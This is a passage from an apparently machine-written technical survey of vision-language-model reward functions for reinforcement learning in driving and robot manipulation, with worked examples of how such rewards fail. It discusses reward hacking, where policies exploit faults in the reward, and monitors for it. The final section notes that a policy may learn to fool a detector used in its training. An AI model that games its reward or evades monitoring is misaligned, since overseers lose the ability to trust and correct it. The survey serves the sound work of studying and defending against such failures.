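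VLM-RL is probably sensitive to wording because the limits on its scores are narrow. A paraphrase that shifted every score by 0.01 would change the target speed by up to a third of the maximum. Huang and colleagues used the same two sentences in all their DriveVLM-RL experiments, so we can't tell from those results how much a paraphrase would matter. One could measure the effect without any training by scoring recorded frames with 20 versions of each sentence.

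DriveVLM-RL's first score uses a top-down picture drawn by the simulator, so rain and glare can't affect it. They can affect the second score, which depends on a detector. Huang and colleagues note that the detector may miss people or animals in bad weather, in unfamiliar scenes, or when something blocks the view, leaving only the first score.

One paper offers a proof that, under certain assumptions, a detector that finds 95% of hazards preserves at least 95% of the value of the VLM's score. But this is an average over a fixed set of scenes, and a policy changes which scenes occur. If most of the missed hazards are pedestrians behind parked vans, the resulting score gives the car no incentive to slow down near vans, even if the average is high.

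### Invented hazards

Generative VLMs sometimes describe things that aren't in the picture. Huang and colleagues give this as a reason not to let such a model control a car directly.

Under DriveVLM-RL's formula, a falsely reported hazard can raise the car's target speed instead of lowering it. Suppose the detector finds a parked bicycle and Qwen wrongly reports a pedestrian crossing the road. The image has a cosine similarity of 0.24 with the clear-road sentence and only 0.20 with the pedestrian sentence, because there is no pedestrian. Half the difference is +0.02, so the mistake raises the score. With the example limits of −0.1 and 0.2 and a top speed of 35 km/h, the target speed rises by about 2 km/h.

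A wrong description of a real hazard is more worrying. If a cyclist is ahead, the correct sentence might have a cosine of 0.26 and the clear-road sentence 0.20, which gives a score of −0.03. If Qwen instead picks a construction-zone sentence with a cosine of 0.21, the score rises to −0.005 and most of the penalty disappears.

### More sentences and multiplied terms

Adding another negative sentence, such as "a car has driven off the road", could help with the off-road fault. Two sentences worked better than one in VLM-RL, which is some support for adding more. But each new sentence covers only a danger that someone thought of, and adding many weakens each one. With a single negative sentence, a rise of 0.06 in its cosine lowers VLM-RL's score by 0.03, which is the whole usable range. If five negative sentences shared the same total weight, the same rise in one of them would lower the score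 by only 0.006.

Using only the highest of the five cosines would avoid this, but one sentence that matches too easily could keep the target speed near zero. DriveVLM-RL uses Qwen to choose the sentence instead, so the reward depends on how well Qwen chooses.

Multiplying the reward's terms protects against a different problem, in which high scores on some terms make up for a low score on another. Suppose a car is far out of its lane, so its lane term is 0.1, while its speed, heading and steadiness terms are all 1. The average of the four is 0.78, but their product is 0.1. Huang and colleagues' ablations don't include a version that adds the same terms, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

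Multiplying the reward terms also can't correct an error in one of them. If CLIP scores a road with a pedestrian on it as fully clear, a car heading straight for the pedestrian at top speed can get close to the full reward until it hits them.

### Thresholds

Huang, Liu and colleagues' remedy, BiMI, replaces the continuous similarity score with a single payment when the score passes a high threshold. It also pays less for instructions that seem to succeed suspiciously often:

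$$r = \max\left(\mathbf{1}[\text{score} \ge \hat{q}] - p,\; 0\right)$$

Here $\hat{q}$ is the threshold, and $p$ is the share of recent steps on which the instruction passed it. An instruction that passes on 10% of steps pays 0.9, while one that passes on 90% pays only 0.1. The table shows the results for the VLM that scores the current frame:

| Reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
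|---|---|---|---|
| Original VLM score | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Threshold only | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| Full BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Full BiMI and novelty bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

BiMI helped a lot in Minigrid, and in Montezuma's Revenge, combining it with the novelty bonus worked much better than using either alone. In Crafter, every version still scored well below the 16.8 the agent scored with no added reward.

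The method would be hard to use for driving. The researchers set the threshold using examples of correct matches so that most real successes pass, but this doesn't limit how many false ones pass. A one-time reward suits a task like fetching a key better than staying safe for 3 kilometres. The method also reduces the reward for frequent successes, so the reward for a clear road would shrink as the policy got better at finding one.

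VLM-RL's limits on the score already provide one benefit of a threshold. A score above 0 gives the same target speed as a score of 0, so the policy gains nothing from reaching scenes that CLIP overrates even more.

### Asking several models

If several reward models disagree about a scene, at least one of them must be wrong. A cautious reward could use the average score minus some multiple of the spread, or the lowest score. Pan and colleagues suggest the related idea of training against a range of possible rewards, but they don't test it.

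In VLM-RL's comparison of four CLIP models, the largest responded to a side collision that barely affected the smallest model's score, so using the lowest score would have caught the danger. But the policy trained with ViT-H-14 hardly moved. If that model's scores are low everywhere, using the lowest of the four would also keep the car almost stationary, so each model would need its own limits before the scores were compared.

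Different CLIP models can also agree on a wrong reward. They are trained on similar captions, so they may all handle negations such as "no" poorly. They would also be given the same prompts, so they could all reward a car for being on the grass.

### Fine-tuning on the policy's own failures

*FuRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that similarity scores from frozen models capture roughly what a task involves but get the details wrong. In one simulated task, a robot arm that had to open a door moved its gripper to where the gripper would be once the door was open, without touching the handle. The arm stayed stuck there because part of the picture looked right.

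Their method keeps the VLM frozen but adds two small trainable networks, one after each encoder. When the arm succeeds, these networks learn to score frames from successful attempts above frames from failed ones, and later frames of a success above earlier ones. For each pair, the loss is

$$L = \max(0,\; r_{\text{worse}} - r_{\text{better}} + \delta)$$

where $\delta$ is the required margin. If the failed frame scores 0.30, the successful one 0.25 and the margin is 0.1, the loss is 0.15. It reaches zero once the successful frame is ahead by 0.1.

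This needs at least one success, which a misled policy may never achieve. So a second policy, trained only on the task's own success reward, takes turns controlling the arm until there are enough successful examples. Before the first success, the networks can also learn from a picture of the finished task.

Fu and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks, with five training runs each:

| Reward | Average success rate |
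|---|---|
| Success reward only | 37% |
| VLM similarity only | 0% |
| Success reward plus frozen CLIP | 38% |
| Success reward plus frozen LIV, a VLM built for robotics | 28% |
| The same, with the second policy taking turns | 54% |
| FuRL with CLIP | 70% |
| FuRL with LIV | 76% |

Adding the frozen models' rewards to the plain success reward did not improve results on average, and adding LIV's may have worsened them. About half of FuRL's improvement over frozen LIV comes from letting a second policy take turns with the first. FuRL's gain over the success reward alone was smaller when the goal's position changed between episodes, at 65% compared with 50%. No method solved the two tasks that required picking something up and then placing or inserting it.

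Huang, Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned their VLMs, yet those models still rewarded falling off cliffs. They were trained on expert play, while FuRL's networks also learn from the policy's failures. This suggests that the choice of data matters more than fine-tuning itself, although the two studies also used different tasks and models.

FuRL isn't zero-shot, because it uses a success reward and trains on task data. It would also need changes for driving. The last frame of a successful drive isn't necessarily safer than the first, so ranking later frames higher makes little sense. A drive that ends in a crash may also include several minutes of good driving, which the networks would learn to score as failure.

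### Watching the policy from outside

Rocamonde and colleagues consider independent monitoring crucial for any agent trained on automated feedback. Pan and colleagues tried to automate this monitoring with detectors that compare a new policy's actions with a trusted policy's in the same situations, and flag the new policy if its actions differ too much.

Pan and colleagues report three detectors, which reached an AUC of up to 0.89 at telling bad policies from acceptable ones. But each scored below 0.60 on at least one of five tasks, where guessing would give 0.50. For the car that never merges, the scores were 0.53, 0.55 and 0.71, based on 23 policies, seven of them bad. A policy that drives much better than the trusted one would also look suspicious. They add that a policy may also learn to fool a detector used in its training.

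A simpler monitor in a simulator is to record collisions, lane departures and completed routes, keep them out of the reward, and plot them against it during training. If the reward keeps rising while the car completes fewer routes, the policy is probably exploiting a fault in the reward. But this only catches harms that somebody measures. For example, the 2024 VLM-RL tests wouldn't show whether a car runs red lights.
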